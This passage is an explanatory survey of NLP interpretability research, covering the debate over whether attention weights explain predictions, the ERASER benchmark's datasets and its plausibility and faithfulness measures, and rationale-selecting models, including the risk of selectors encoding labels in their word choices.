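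One study measured faithfulness by masking each word in turn to find the one whose loss lowered the classifier's confidence most, then counting how many words a reader would have to check, in order of attention, before reaching it. On a dataset about who helps or harms whom (GFBF), the average for correct predictions was 8.5 words with ordinary attention. The words ranked above the most influential one held 78% of the attention, against about 50% for a random ranking, so the weights were systematically misplaced. Training on human rationales, the words that people had marked, cut the count to 2.0 words, and as few as 100 rationales did nearly as well. This training also made the attention more plausible by bringing it closer to those rationales.

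On a second dataset, of opinions in news articles (MPQA), the same training made attention plausible without making it faithful. Crowd workers preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied. But a reader checking words in order of attention would have had to check 17 to find the most influential one, and the words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, which again is worse than chance. The researchers suspect this happened because the human rationales were longer on this dataset and included filler, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over", so training increased the attention on words the classifier did not need.

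The faithfulness measure masks one word at a time, so it has the weakness shown earlier with "superb" and "excellent". But the two datasets show that training attention to look plausible to people can improve faithfulness or leave it poor, and a reader can't tell from the heat maps alone which has happened.

### Which claims survive

The experiments support a narrower claim than "Attention is not explanation." When a classifier's encoder mixes information across words, the size of a word's attention weight doesn't establish whether the classifier relied on that word. The weights are much more reliable evidence when the encoder does little or no mixing, and ordinary training does lead attention to favour informative words.

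In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) thought that researchers debating attention were focusing on the wrong method. Most of the papers aimed to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed for that purpose. Gradient methods, for example, take into account the whole computation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe one point along the way. Critics had even judged attention by its agreement with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova asked why one wouldn't then use the gradients. Using attention saves one backward pass through the network, which they considered too little to matter.

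They did not claim that saliency methods are reliable, and they allowed that attention might suit other users and purposes. They cited an experiment in which highlights from attention trained on human rationales helped people finish a task faster. They also relayed a concern that results in this debate may not carry over between single-text classification and translation. Classifying a single text hardly requires attention, as the equal-weights test had shown, whereas translation suffers badly without it.

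Other researchers tried to make attention weights better explanations. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts, including training on human rationales, forcing most weights to zero, and taking the length of each vector into account. Forcing most weights to zero leaves a shorter list of weighted vectors, but *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) points out that this list is no easier to interpret if each vector still mixes information from many words.

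BERT and its relatives have many attention layers, so explaining their predictions with attention requires combining the weights across layers. Sarpong and Commey name two standard methods. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers together to estimate how much of each input word reaches the top layer. Relevance propagation starts from the score for the predicted label and works backward, dividing it among the inputs of each layer, including layers that attention weights don't cover. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proved that the rules in one recent version of relevance propagation violate the basic requirement that two networks computing the same function should get the same explanation.

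A more recent test supports the case against raw attention weights. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, compared explanation methods on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news topics, using comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a related measure. SHAP, which estimates a word's effect by hiding many different combinations of words, was among the best. Scores from attention alone were notably worse. But multiplying the attention from BERT's special marker by its gradient gave results close to SHAP's, and this requires only one forward and one backward pass. Serrano and Smith had also found that the product of gradient and weight often did well. Attention therefore seems to contain useful information about a prediction, provided it is combined with something that connects it to the output, such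 as the gradient.

Eggen and colleagues caution that they measure only how the output changes when words are masked, and that attention may encode relations between words that these measurements don't capture. Their ranking also depends on whether the masking tests are sound.

Some developers still present attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case, and presents the model's attention over sentences as a partial explanation. It cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that an explanation need not be the only one. It also tests how the predictions change when the sentences with the most attention are removed, a check that many users of heat maps did not run before 2019. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*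 (2026) describes the question of whether attention explains predictions as still contested, and notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers, not from models that generate text.

### No common test

The researchers in this exchange could rarely compare results directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter reused Jain and Wallace's datasets and code, which allowed them to reply so specifically. Serrano and Smith used other data, and even their IMDb reviews had ten possible ratings, while Jain and Wallace's had two labels. Only the two datasets on relations within a sentence came with human rationales, so on the others nobody could check whether the highlighted words were the ones people would mark.

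The studies also judged methods by different measures: rank correlation, the distance to alternative weights, the number of removals before a label flips, the F1 of a second network and the number of words a reader must check. No study applied all five to the same explanations.

The researchers also meant different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace required an explanation to identify the words responsible for the output. Serrano and Smith wanted it to rank the vectors that enter one layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted either a plausible or a faithful account, depending on the purpose.

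## Why was ERASER proposed, and what data does it contain?

DeYoung and colleagues released ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) in November 2019 to give researchers a common set of texts and measures. Two of the seven authors, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, had written *Attention is not Explanation* earlier that year. The team complained that research on explanations in general lacked common tests, so nobody could tell whether the methods were improving.

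DeYoung and colleagues were inspired by GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks on which researchers compare models by common scores. They credited these benchmarks with rapid progress in general-purpose language models, and hoped a shared benchmark would do the same for explanations. The comparison is imperfect because tasks like those in GLUE have correct answers to score a model against, while annotators can't supply any for faithfulness.

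DeYoung and colleagues said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question, and offered comprehensiveness and sufficiency as simple measures for a first version of ERASER. They planned to publish scores on a "results board" that would not privilege any measure over the others. They also released the test sets publicly, whereas many benchmarks keep the answers hidden, partly because they did not consider the choice of measures settled. This lets anyone try a new measure on the same data, but it also makes it possible to tune a method to the test set.

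In their announcement for Salesforce, where three of them worked, DeYoung and colleagues made the bolder claim that ERASER was the first effort to standardise language tasks for interpretability, though they repeated that no single metric covers everything that makes supporting evidence good. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) describe the risk that researchers will optimise for whatever a successful benchmark measures. If that measure is a poor stand-in for the quality of an explanation, scores may improve without the explanations improving.

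### Seven datasets

ERASER contains seven existing datasets, all with human rationales, converted to one format. DeYoung and colleagues left out the free-text explanations that came with two of the datasets, so the benchmark covers only explanations that select part of the input.

The last column of the table gives the average share of the text that annotators marked in the training data.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Labels | Average length in tokens | Usual unit of the human rationale | Share marked |
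|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 3 | 16 | Words | 27.3% |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | 5 | 28 | Words and phrases | 26.6% |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right | 2 | 303 | Sentences | 17.4% |
| FEVER | Whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 2 | 327 | Sentences | 20.0% |
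| Movie Reviews | Whether a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 774 | Phrases | 9.35% |
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question about a Wikipedia article is yes or no | 2 | 3,583 | One paragraph | 6.64% |
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical trial found that a treatment increased an outcome, decreased it, or made no significant difference | 3 | 4,761 | Passages of about 39 tokens | 1.34% |

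Movie Reviews, which uses the reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated, is the only dataset where the classifier labels a single text. e-SNLI and FEVER were also classification tasks from the start, but their labels describe how two texts relate. Evidence Inference pairs an article with a prompt that names a treatment, an alternative to compare it with, and an outcome.

The other three are question-answering datasets, recast as classification. BoolQ needed little recasting because its answers were already yes or no. In MultiRC, each proposed answer becomes a separate case to label true or false, so 539 passages produce about 32,000 cases. For CoS-E, the classifier reads the question with all five answers and picks one. The answers change with every question, so the labels have no fixed meaning, unlike "positive" and "negative".

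DeYoung and colleagues altered some datasets to fit the benchmark. They removed FEVER's "not enough information" label, presumably because such claims have no supporting text to mark. BoolQ's creators had not kept the versions of the Wikipedia articles they used, so DeYoung and colleagues searched an archive from December 2018 for the closest match to each original passage and dropped the questions without a good match.

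The wide range of lengths was meant to encourage models that can select a word in one task and a paragraph in another, but it also makes results harder to compare across the benchmark. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so DeYoung and colleagues could not run it on BoolQ or Evidence Inference when they scored saliency methods. They used a simpler network for those two, so a difference between scores on Evidence Inference and e-SNLI may come from the classifier rather than the explanation method.

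The rules for marking text differed as well. In e-SNLI they depended on the label:

- If the second sentence followed from the first, annotators had to mark at least one word in the first.
- If the sentences contradicted each other, they had to mark a word in both.
- If neither was the case, they could mark words only in the second sentence.

A rationale with no words from the first sentence can therefore belong only to the "neither" label, so the position of the marked words can reveal the label. Such rationales are also poor evidence when read alone. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives an example in which the first sentence describes a shirtless man in white shorts and the second has him running on the sidewalk. The marked words are about the running, and without the first sentence, a reader can't tell whether the second follows from it. This rationale is not sufficient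 for a prediction, although DeYoung and colleagues expected rationales to be sufficient by definition.

### Marking all the evidence

A human rationale can support a label and still leave out other evidence for it. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate this with a short review whose author calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste any more words on it. An annotator who marks only the quoted phrase has given a good reason for the negative label, but the refusal alone also shows that the review is negative.

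Such gaps distort any comparison with a model's explanation. If the explanation highlights the refusal to waste words, this counts as an error, even though most readers would accept it as a reason. Recall, the share of marked text that the explanation highlights, can also be high even when the explanation misses some of the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore wanted human rationales that mark all the supporting text. They call these rationales "comprehensive", a term unrelated to their comprehensiveness measure.

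The ERASER paper describes the rationales in e-SNLI, CoS-E, MultiRC and FEVER as already "more or less" exhaustive. This is doubtful for MultiRC. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, its creators collected them to check that each question required several sentences to answer, so the rationales may not include every sentence that supports the answer.

For the other three datasets, DeYoung and colleagues paid for new annotations:

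- **Movie Reviews:** two fluent English speakers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, marked the 200 test reviews. A review took about five minutes.
- **Evidence Inference:** four medical professionals, also from Upwork, marked 125 articles, with one person per article. An article took 31 minutes and cost $13 on average.
- **BoolQ:** workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk marked 199 articles, with three people per article. They received $1.50 for a task that took 21 minutes on average, or about $4.30 an hour. DeYoung and colleagues had expected it to be quicker and said that the low rate was unintended.

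Two of the datasets have both kinds of marking in their validation data, which researchers use to check a model during development. The passage counts are averages calculated from the totals.

| Validation data | Cases | Share of text marked | Passages per case | Tokens per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, original marking | 150 | 7.45% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Movie Reviews, exhaustive marking | 50 | 19.10% | 11.8 | 12.8 |
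| Evidence Inference, original marking | 972 | 1.38% | 1.3 | 40.3 |
| Evidence Inference, exhaustive marking | 101 | 4.47% | 5.0 | 35.2 |

The 50 exhaustively marked reviews are different from the 150 with the original marking, so part of the gap could come from the reviews themselves. Still, the marked share is more than two and a half times as large. In Evidence Inference, the increase comes entirely from additional passages, probably because a medical article reports its main result in several places. In Movie Reviews, the annotators marked more passages, and the passages were nearly twice as long, so some of the extra text may be context around a judgement rather than further evidence.

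The training reviews kept their original marks, which creates a mismatch for models that learn to imitate human rationales. Suppose such a model learns to select 9.35% of a review, as the training annotators did, and everything it selects is correct. If the exhaustive rationale covers 19.10% of the review, the model has found only about half of it. Its precision (the share of its selection that is marked) would be perfect, but its F1 would be only about 0.66.

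### Measuring overlap with human rationales

ERASER has three measures of plausibility, and all of them compare an explanation with a human rationale. Suppose a review reads "Slow start but a superb cast and really very funny". An annotator marks "a superb cast" and "really very funny" as support for a positive label. The explanation highlights "slow", "superb" and "very funny". (The review and the highlights are invented.)

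**Intersection-over-union F1** compares whole phrases. The intersection over union (IOU) of two phrases is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of tokens that at least one of them covers. "Very funny" and "really very funny" share two tokens out of three, so their IOU is 0.67. The IOU of "superb" and "a superb cast" is 0.33. ERASER counts a highlighted phrase as a match if its IOU with a marked phrase is above 0.5, so only "very funny" matches. One of three highlighted phrases is a match, and the explanation has found one of two marked phrases:

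F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1/3 × 1/2 / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.40

**Token F1** is calculated from single tokens rather than phrases. Three of the four highlighted tokens are marked, so precision is 0.75. Three of the six marked tokens are highlighted, so recall is 0.50. Token F1 is therefore 0.60.

**AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, is for methods that score every token, and it doesn't require choosing how many tokens to highlight. Suppose the method ranks the ten tokens as in the table. Precision and recall are recalculated at each row, as if the explanation highlighted that token and every token above it.

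| Rank | Token | Marked by the annotator? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | Yes | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 2 | funny | Yes | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | slow | No | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | very | Yes | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | cast | Yes | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 6 | really | Yes | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 7 | but | No | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 8 | start | No | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 9 | a | Yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 | and | No | 0.60 | 1.00 |

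The area under the precision-recall curve, with the points joined by straight lines, is 0.82. A perfect ranking, with all six marked tokens at the top, would score 1. In a long text, a random ranking scores about the fraction of tokens that annotators marked. Random ranking had an AUPRC of 0.014 on Evidence Inference, so a score of 0.3 would be impressive there but poor on a dataset where annotators marked a third of the text.

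The same explanation gets 0.40, 0.60 or 0.82, depending on the measure. IOU F1 is low because the explanation picked "superb" without the words around it, which most readers would hardly count as a mistake. Later software calculates IOU scores differently. The toolkit EvalxNLP has a measure also called IOU F1, but it compares all the highlighted tokens in a text with all the marked ones. According to EvalxNLP's *Evaluation Metrics*, it reports the share of texts where the overlap is at least 0.5. Here the overlap is three tokens out of seven, or 0.43, so the review would count as a failure. The evaluation library ferret would report 0.43. Published IOU scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same definition.

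All these measures are also indirect, because nobody reads the explanation and judges how convincing it is. Schlegel and colleagues point out that overlap scores are not guaranteed to match human intuition.

Another problem is that when the classifier is wrong, the human rationale supports a label that the classifier did not choose. This can happen often on CoS-E. A BERT model that Chiang and Lee (2022) trained on it for *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* picked the right answer only 48.5% of the time.

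### How far annotators agree

If human rationales are to serve as a reference, different people should mark roughly the same text. DeYoung and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because annotators leave most tokens unmarked. Two people who each mark a random tenth of a text will agree on about 82% of its tokens, mostly because both left them blank, but their κ will be about 0.

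| Dataset | κ | Token F1 | Annotators per text | Texts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.85 | 0.87 | 2 | 24 |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 0.80 | 3 | 9,807 |
| MultiRC | 0.73 | 0.75 | 2 | 99 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.71 | 0.80 | 2 | 96 |
| CoS-E | 0.62 | 0.65 | 2 | 100 |
| BoolQ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 3 | 199 |

DeYoung and colleagues describe this agreement as "substantial or better". They have no figure for Evidence Inference, because only one professional marked each article.

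On BoolQ, a typical annotator has a token F1 of 0.62 against the reference, so a model's explanation that also scores 0.62 agrees with the reference about as well as a person does. A higher score would not clearly mean a better explanation.

The figures probably overstate how much people agree. For e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own marks. Three people who each independently marked a random half of the tokens would get a κ of 0.5 by this method. On the remaining datasets, members of the ERASER team marked a sample and compared their marks with the existing ones. For FEVER, which has the highest κ, the sample was 24 texts.

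A larger study of film reviews found much lower agreement on rationales. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues asked 332 people to label the same ten reviews and mark their reasons. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which also corrects for chance and can handle any number of annotators. α was close to 1 for the labels but around 0.3 for the rationales, even among people with the same instructions and software. Among participants given Zaidan and colleagues' instructions, a quarter marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

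The software also affected which words participants marked. Those who could drag the mouse across several words tended to mark "worst movie I have seen", while those who had to click each word separately tended to mark "worst movie". An explanation that highlights "worst movie" would match the shorter phrase perfectly, but its IOU with the longer one is only 0.4, below ERASER's threshold. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that such low agreement casts doubt on using human rationales as ground truth, and they name ERASER as an example.

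Movie Reviews may have similar differences between annotators. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) calls the dataset's rationales inconsistent, citing one review with only very short marked phrases and another with several marked sentences.

Chiang and Lee found that uneven marking can change which explanation method looks better. They selected reliable workers by hand, then had them mark 100 sentences from film reviews under seven sets of instructions. Workers marked 21% of the words when told to mark those whose removal would make them less confident of the label, and 45% when shown examples with whole phrases marked.

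Chiang and Lee then compared explanations of a BERT classifier with each set of marks, again using κ. Against the marks based on removal, integrated gradients scored 0.47 and plain gradients 0.42. Against the marks based on whole phrases, integrated gradients scored 0.34 and plain gradients 0.41. The explanations were the same in both comparisons, so the ranking changed because the annotators' instructions differed. Chiang and Lee note that ERASER gives no exact instructions for the three datasets that DeYoung and colleagues had re-marked, which makes it hard to know which methods those marks favour.

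Human rationales are still good enough to identify a poor explanation, such as one that highlights "Posting" or a comma, but they are a weak basis for ranking two methods whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

One response is to keep the disagreement in the data by giving each token a graded score that reflects how annotators differed. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Disagreeing Rationales*. They describe ERASER's measures as the common choice for evaluating explanations of hate-speech classifiers, and object to reference rationales that keep only what most annotators marked. In one post from their data, two annotators chose the label "hate speech" and a third chose "offensive". Only the third marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", so a majority vote removes all three words. However, all three of ERASER's plausibility measures, in their standard form, need a yes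 or no for every token in the reference, so anyone using them with graded scores has to choose a cut-off again.

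## How does ERASER score faithfulness?

ERASER's two faithfulness measures compare a classifier's confidence before and after removing part of the text. Comprehensiveness is measured by removing the rationale, and sufficiency by removing everything else. DeYoung and colleagues adapted both measures from earlier methods for training classifiers.

### Where the measures come from

Zaidan and colleagues had trained their classifier to score a film review higher for the correct label than a copy with a highlighted passage deleted, which they called a contrast example. With μ as the required margin, the condition was:

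score of the original review − score of the contrast example ≥ μ

Comprehensiveness is the difference on the left-hand side of this condition, computed with probabilities instead of scores and the explanation's highlights instead of the annotator's. Zaidan and colleagues took the annotator's highlights as correct and adjusted the classifier to fit them, whereas ERASER keeps the classifier fixed and uses the difference to judge the explanation's highlights.

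The names come from Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, who worked on extract-then-predict models. They wanted a rationale R, selected from a text X with correct label Y, to meet three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the rationale predicts the label as well as the whole text does, or p(Y | R) = p(Y | X).
- **Comprehensiveness:** the unselected text Rᶜ leaves more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by at least a margin h, or H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h.
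- **Compactness:** the rationale consists of few words in few separate pieces.

These conditions concern the evidence in the text, regardless of the classifier. To check comprehensiveness, Yu and colleagues trained a new predictor on the unselected words, whereas ERASER runs the existing classifier on them. If those words contain evidence that the existing classifier never learned to use, the rationale fails Yu and colleagues' condition but can still score highly in ERASER.

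### The two formulas

Let x be the text, r the rationale and j the label that the classifier predicts for x. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that the classifier gives to label j, and x∖r for the text without the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Shanklin and colleagues point out that the label stays fixed throughout the comparison. If the classifier switches from "positive" to "negative" after the deletion, the formula still uses the probability of "positive".

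High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both count as signs of faithfulness. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a high score means that the rationale was *not* sufficient.

For example, suppose a classifier gives a 0.90 probability of "positive" to the review "The plot is tired, but the acting is wonderful and the ending moved me". The table scores four possible explanations. (All the numbers are invented.)

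| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful", "moved" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| "wonderful" | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "plot", "ending" | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| "tired" | 0.97 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

The explanation in the top row scores best on both measures. Its sufficiency is negative because the classifier is more confident when given the two words of praise without "tired". A negative score only means that some of the text outside the explanation counted against the label, so it isn't a problem.

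Comprehensiveness is negative when the classifier gives its predicted label a higher probability without the highlighted words. DeYoung and colleagues call this counterintuitive if those words were the reason for the prediction. But "tired" did affect the classifier, by lowering the probability of "positive". An explanation that correctly shows this effect gets a bad score, because only words that support the predicted label raise comprehensiveness.

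Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, give the range of both measures as −1 to 1. The range for a single text is narrower because the probability can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. The classifier started at 0.90 for this review, so both scores must lie between −0.10 and 0.90. If it had started at 0.55, even a perfect explanation could not have had a comprehensiveness above 0.55. A confident classifier can therefore get higher scores than a less confident one without having better explanations.

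### Two words that do the same job

Suppose the same classifier gives "A gripping film with a dazzling cast" a 0.96 probability of being positive, and that either word of praise is enough to convince it, as with "superb" and "excellent" earlier. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
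| "gripping" | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| "dazzling" | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

An explanation that highlights only "gripping" has a comprehensiveness of 0.02, barely higher than the 0.01 for "plot" and "ending" in the other review. DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness in two ways, and this low score is fair under only the first. They introduce it as a check on whether the rationale contains all the features needed for the prediction, which "gripping" alone does not. But they also write that a low score suggests the rationale did not influence the prediction, and this doesn't follow when another word can support the same prediction after "gripping" is removed.

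Sufficiency helps to distinguish the two cases. "Gripping" is nearly enough by itself to produce the prediction, while "plot" and "ending" are not. A rationale with low scores on both measures is probably one of several that would have been enough. Even then, sufficiency doesn't measure how much "gripping" contributed while "dazzling" was there, because it tests the classifier's response to "gripping" on its own.

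### From token scores to a rationale

The formulas require a definite set of words, but methods such as LIME and gradients score every token. DeYoung and colleagues offer two ways to use these scores to select words.

One way to turn saliency scores into a rationale is to keep the k_d highest-scoring tokens, where k_d is the average length of the human rationales in dataset d. In Movie Reviews, annotators marked 9.35% of the training text, and reviews average 774 tokens, so k_d would be about 72. Each measure then takes only one more run of the classifier, whereas leave-one-out scores would take 774 runs for an average review.

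The other way avoids choosing a single length. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the falls in probability. They call the result AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. The idea comes from image classification, where Samek and colleagues removed regions of a picture in order of importance and recorded how the output changed. With r₀ for the empty set and r₁ to r₅ for the five growing sets of tokens, the comprehensiveness version is

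AOPC = 1/(5 + 1) × Σₖ₌₀⁵ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖rₖ)ⱼ]

The table works this out for an invented review of 200 tokens.

| Share of top-ranked tokens | Number of tokens | Probability after removing them | Fall | Probability after keeping only them | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
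| 20% | 40 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

For comprehensiveness, the falls in probability add up to 1.86, and dividing by six gives 0.31. The top row, where no tokens are removed, adds zero to the sum but still counts in the denominator, which lowers every score by a sixth. Even if the probability fell from 0.90 to zero in all five other rows, the score would be only 0.75.

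DeYoung and colleagues say that sufficiency works analogously. If we take this literally, the top row keeps no tokens, and its fall depends on what the classifier predicts for an empty text. Sufficiency is then 0.72/6 = 0.12. Leaving out that row and dividing by five gives 0.064. Both conventions rank explanations of the same prediction in the same order, because the empty text is the same for all of them, but scores from one can't be compared with scores from the other.

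AOPC favours methods that rank the decisive words at the very top, because deleting a word in the top 1% affects all five steps, while deleting one just inside the 50% cutoff affects only one.

The percentages are meant to make texts of different lengths comparable, but they work poorly for very short texts. In Evidence Inference, 1% of an average text is about 48 tokens, but an average e-SNLI text has only 16 tokens, so 1% is a sixth of a token and 5% is still less than one. Depending on how the software rounds, these two steps remove either nothing or the same single token from the e-SNLI text. The 50% step has a separate problem because a text missing half its tokens is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the texts the classifier was trained on.

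Because the scores depend on the classifier, DeYoung and colleagues also report them for random rankings, averaged over ten runs. On Movie Reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.058 for the random rankings. Its sufficiency was 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random.

### Does the human length matter?

Because k_d comes from human rationales, people's habits influence a measure that is supposed to be independent of them. They affect only the number of words in an explanation, and the measure does not reward choosing the words that people would mark. If a classifier relied on commas, an explanation consisting of 72 commas could still get an excellent score.

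This can distort comparisons between methods. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on the rating "7 / 10" at the end of a review. A method that ranks those three tokens first and a method that ranks them just inside the top 72 will get similar scores, because the tokens are deleted in both cases. If the classifier instead combines weak evidence from 300 words, every method will look poor when only 72 tokens are deleted. We can't tell which kind of classifier we have from the length of the passages that people mark.

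The length of the human rationales also varies. With the exhaustive marking of Movie Reviews, which covered 19.10% of the text, k_d would be about 148 tokens instead of 72. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, which used ERASER's version of the reviews, reports a human rationale length of 31% of the text.

AOPC doesn't have this problem because its five percentages, though arbitrary, are the same for every dataset and don't depend on the annotators' instructions. All the faithfulness scores that DeYoung and colleagues published for their baseline methods are AOPC scores.

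### Models that receive no faithfulness score

DeYoung and colleagues did not calculate comprehensiveness or sufficiency for extract-then-predict models, which they regarded as "inherently faithful". For these models, they reported only how well the selected words matched human rationales. They note in a footnote that treating the models as faithful assumes the selector and the predictor are independent.

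Leaving out sufficiency makes sense because the predictor sees only the rationale, so removing the rest of the text can't change its output. Comprehensiveness, however, could show whether the selector had left out important evidence. Yu and colleagues had proposed their version of it for this kind of model.

In one of ERASER's own results, a model of the kind introduced by Lei and colleagues, trained without human rationales, classified film reviews with an F1 of 0.920. The phrases it selected had an IOU F1 of only 0.012 against human rationales, though its token F1 was 0.322. The selector may have picked out real evidence in scattered words, or its selection may have conveyed the label to the predictor in some other way. ERASER has no score that distinguishes these possibilities.

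### Passing on the label in code

The selector reads the whole text and can often infer the label. It could then encode the label in its choice of words, regardless of what those words mean. Yu and colleagues call this degeneration. In their example, the selector picks the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one, so the predictor can always get the label right by detecting which position the word came from.

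This rationale is as short as possible and fully sufficient. It is also faithful by construction, since the predictor used nothing else. But it doesn't explain the label at all, because the selector had already determined the label. Ordinary training doesn't discourage such a code, because it trains both parts of the model together to get the label right.

Yu and colleagues looked for codes in practice by training Lei and colleagues' model on beer reviews, with a penalty for selecting more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces of text. The model tended to select colours. For one positive review, it selected "dark-brown/black color" and left out the "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector used some colour words to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". The result suggests a code but doesn't prove one, because reviewers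 may really prefer beers of certain colours. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text.

Another experiment, by Yu and colleagues, gives stronger evidence. Their selector first predicts the label from the full text, then uses that prediction to choose words, so it can easily learn a code that signals the label through its choice of words. They also trained a separate predictor on the words left over. The results below are for reviews of a beer's appearance, with about eight words selected per review.

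| How the words were selected | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Lei and colleagues' model, with control | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector that receives the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Selector that receives the predicted label, with control | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Without the control, the selector that received the label seemed to work well. The eight words it selected gave 87.0% accuracy, against 87.1% for the full text. But the unselected words still gave 85.8%, more than the words left over after a random selection. The selector had therefore removed less useful evidence from the review than a random selection would, yet its partner predicted far better from its words than from random ones. The most likely reason is that the choice of words conveyed the label.

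The control in the table is Yu and colleagues' remedy. During training, an additional predictor tries to guess the label from the unselected words, and the selector pays a penalty unless that predictor does worse than the main one by a set margin:

penalty = max(main predictor's error − additional predictor's error + h, 0)

The selector can now avoid the penalty only by moving the real evidence into the rationale. With the control, accuracy from the unselected words dropped from 85.8% to 73.6%, while accuracy from the selected words dropped by 1.7 points. Two people also tried to guess the label with the selected words masked. They said they had too little information for 54.0% of the reviews with the controlled selector, compared with 43.5% for Lei and colleagues' model.

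Even with the control, the unselected words remained almost as useful as the selected ones on a task of matching similar questions about the Ubuntu operating system. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to their training procedure and partly to the questions, which contain more informative words than a short rationale can hold. The control also can't guarantee that the predictor uses the selected evidence, because a selector could include all the right words and still add a comma as a code for "positive", which the predictor could rely on instead.

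### Training the two parts separately

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* brought together both sides of the attention dispute, with Jain and Wallace as well as Wiegreffe and Pinter among its four authors. Their method, FRESH, trains the selector and the predictor separately:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Score every token with any saliency method, such as attention or gradients.
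3. Keep the k highest-scoring tokens, or the unbroken passage of k tokens with the highest total score.
4. Train a new classifier that sees only the selected text.

FRESH was designed mainly to make training easier. Lei and colleagues' model needed an extensive search for good settings and gave unstable results. When it selected separate words, its F1 on film-review sentences ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across random seeds, while FRESH with attention scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.82. On full film reviews, FRESH reached 0.94 using 30% of the text, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full text.

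Separate training also makes a code less likely, because the selector gets no feedback from the new classifier and so training can't coordinate the two. But a code is still possible. The token scores come from a classifier that was given the whole text, so the selection may depend on the label in ways unrelated to the meaning of the words. For example, if gradients happened to favour full stops in positive reviews and commas in negative ones, the new classifier could learn to predict the label from the punctuation, although nobody trained the selector to produce this pattern.

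One way to look for such a code is to have people, who don't know it, predict the label from the selected words. In the FRESH experiments, people who saw only the selected passage from a film review got the label right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for a random passage and 99% for the human rationale, so the selected passages contained real evidence. On MultiRC the figures were 69%, 65% and 87%, so the selected passages were barely more useful to people than random ones.

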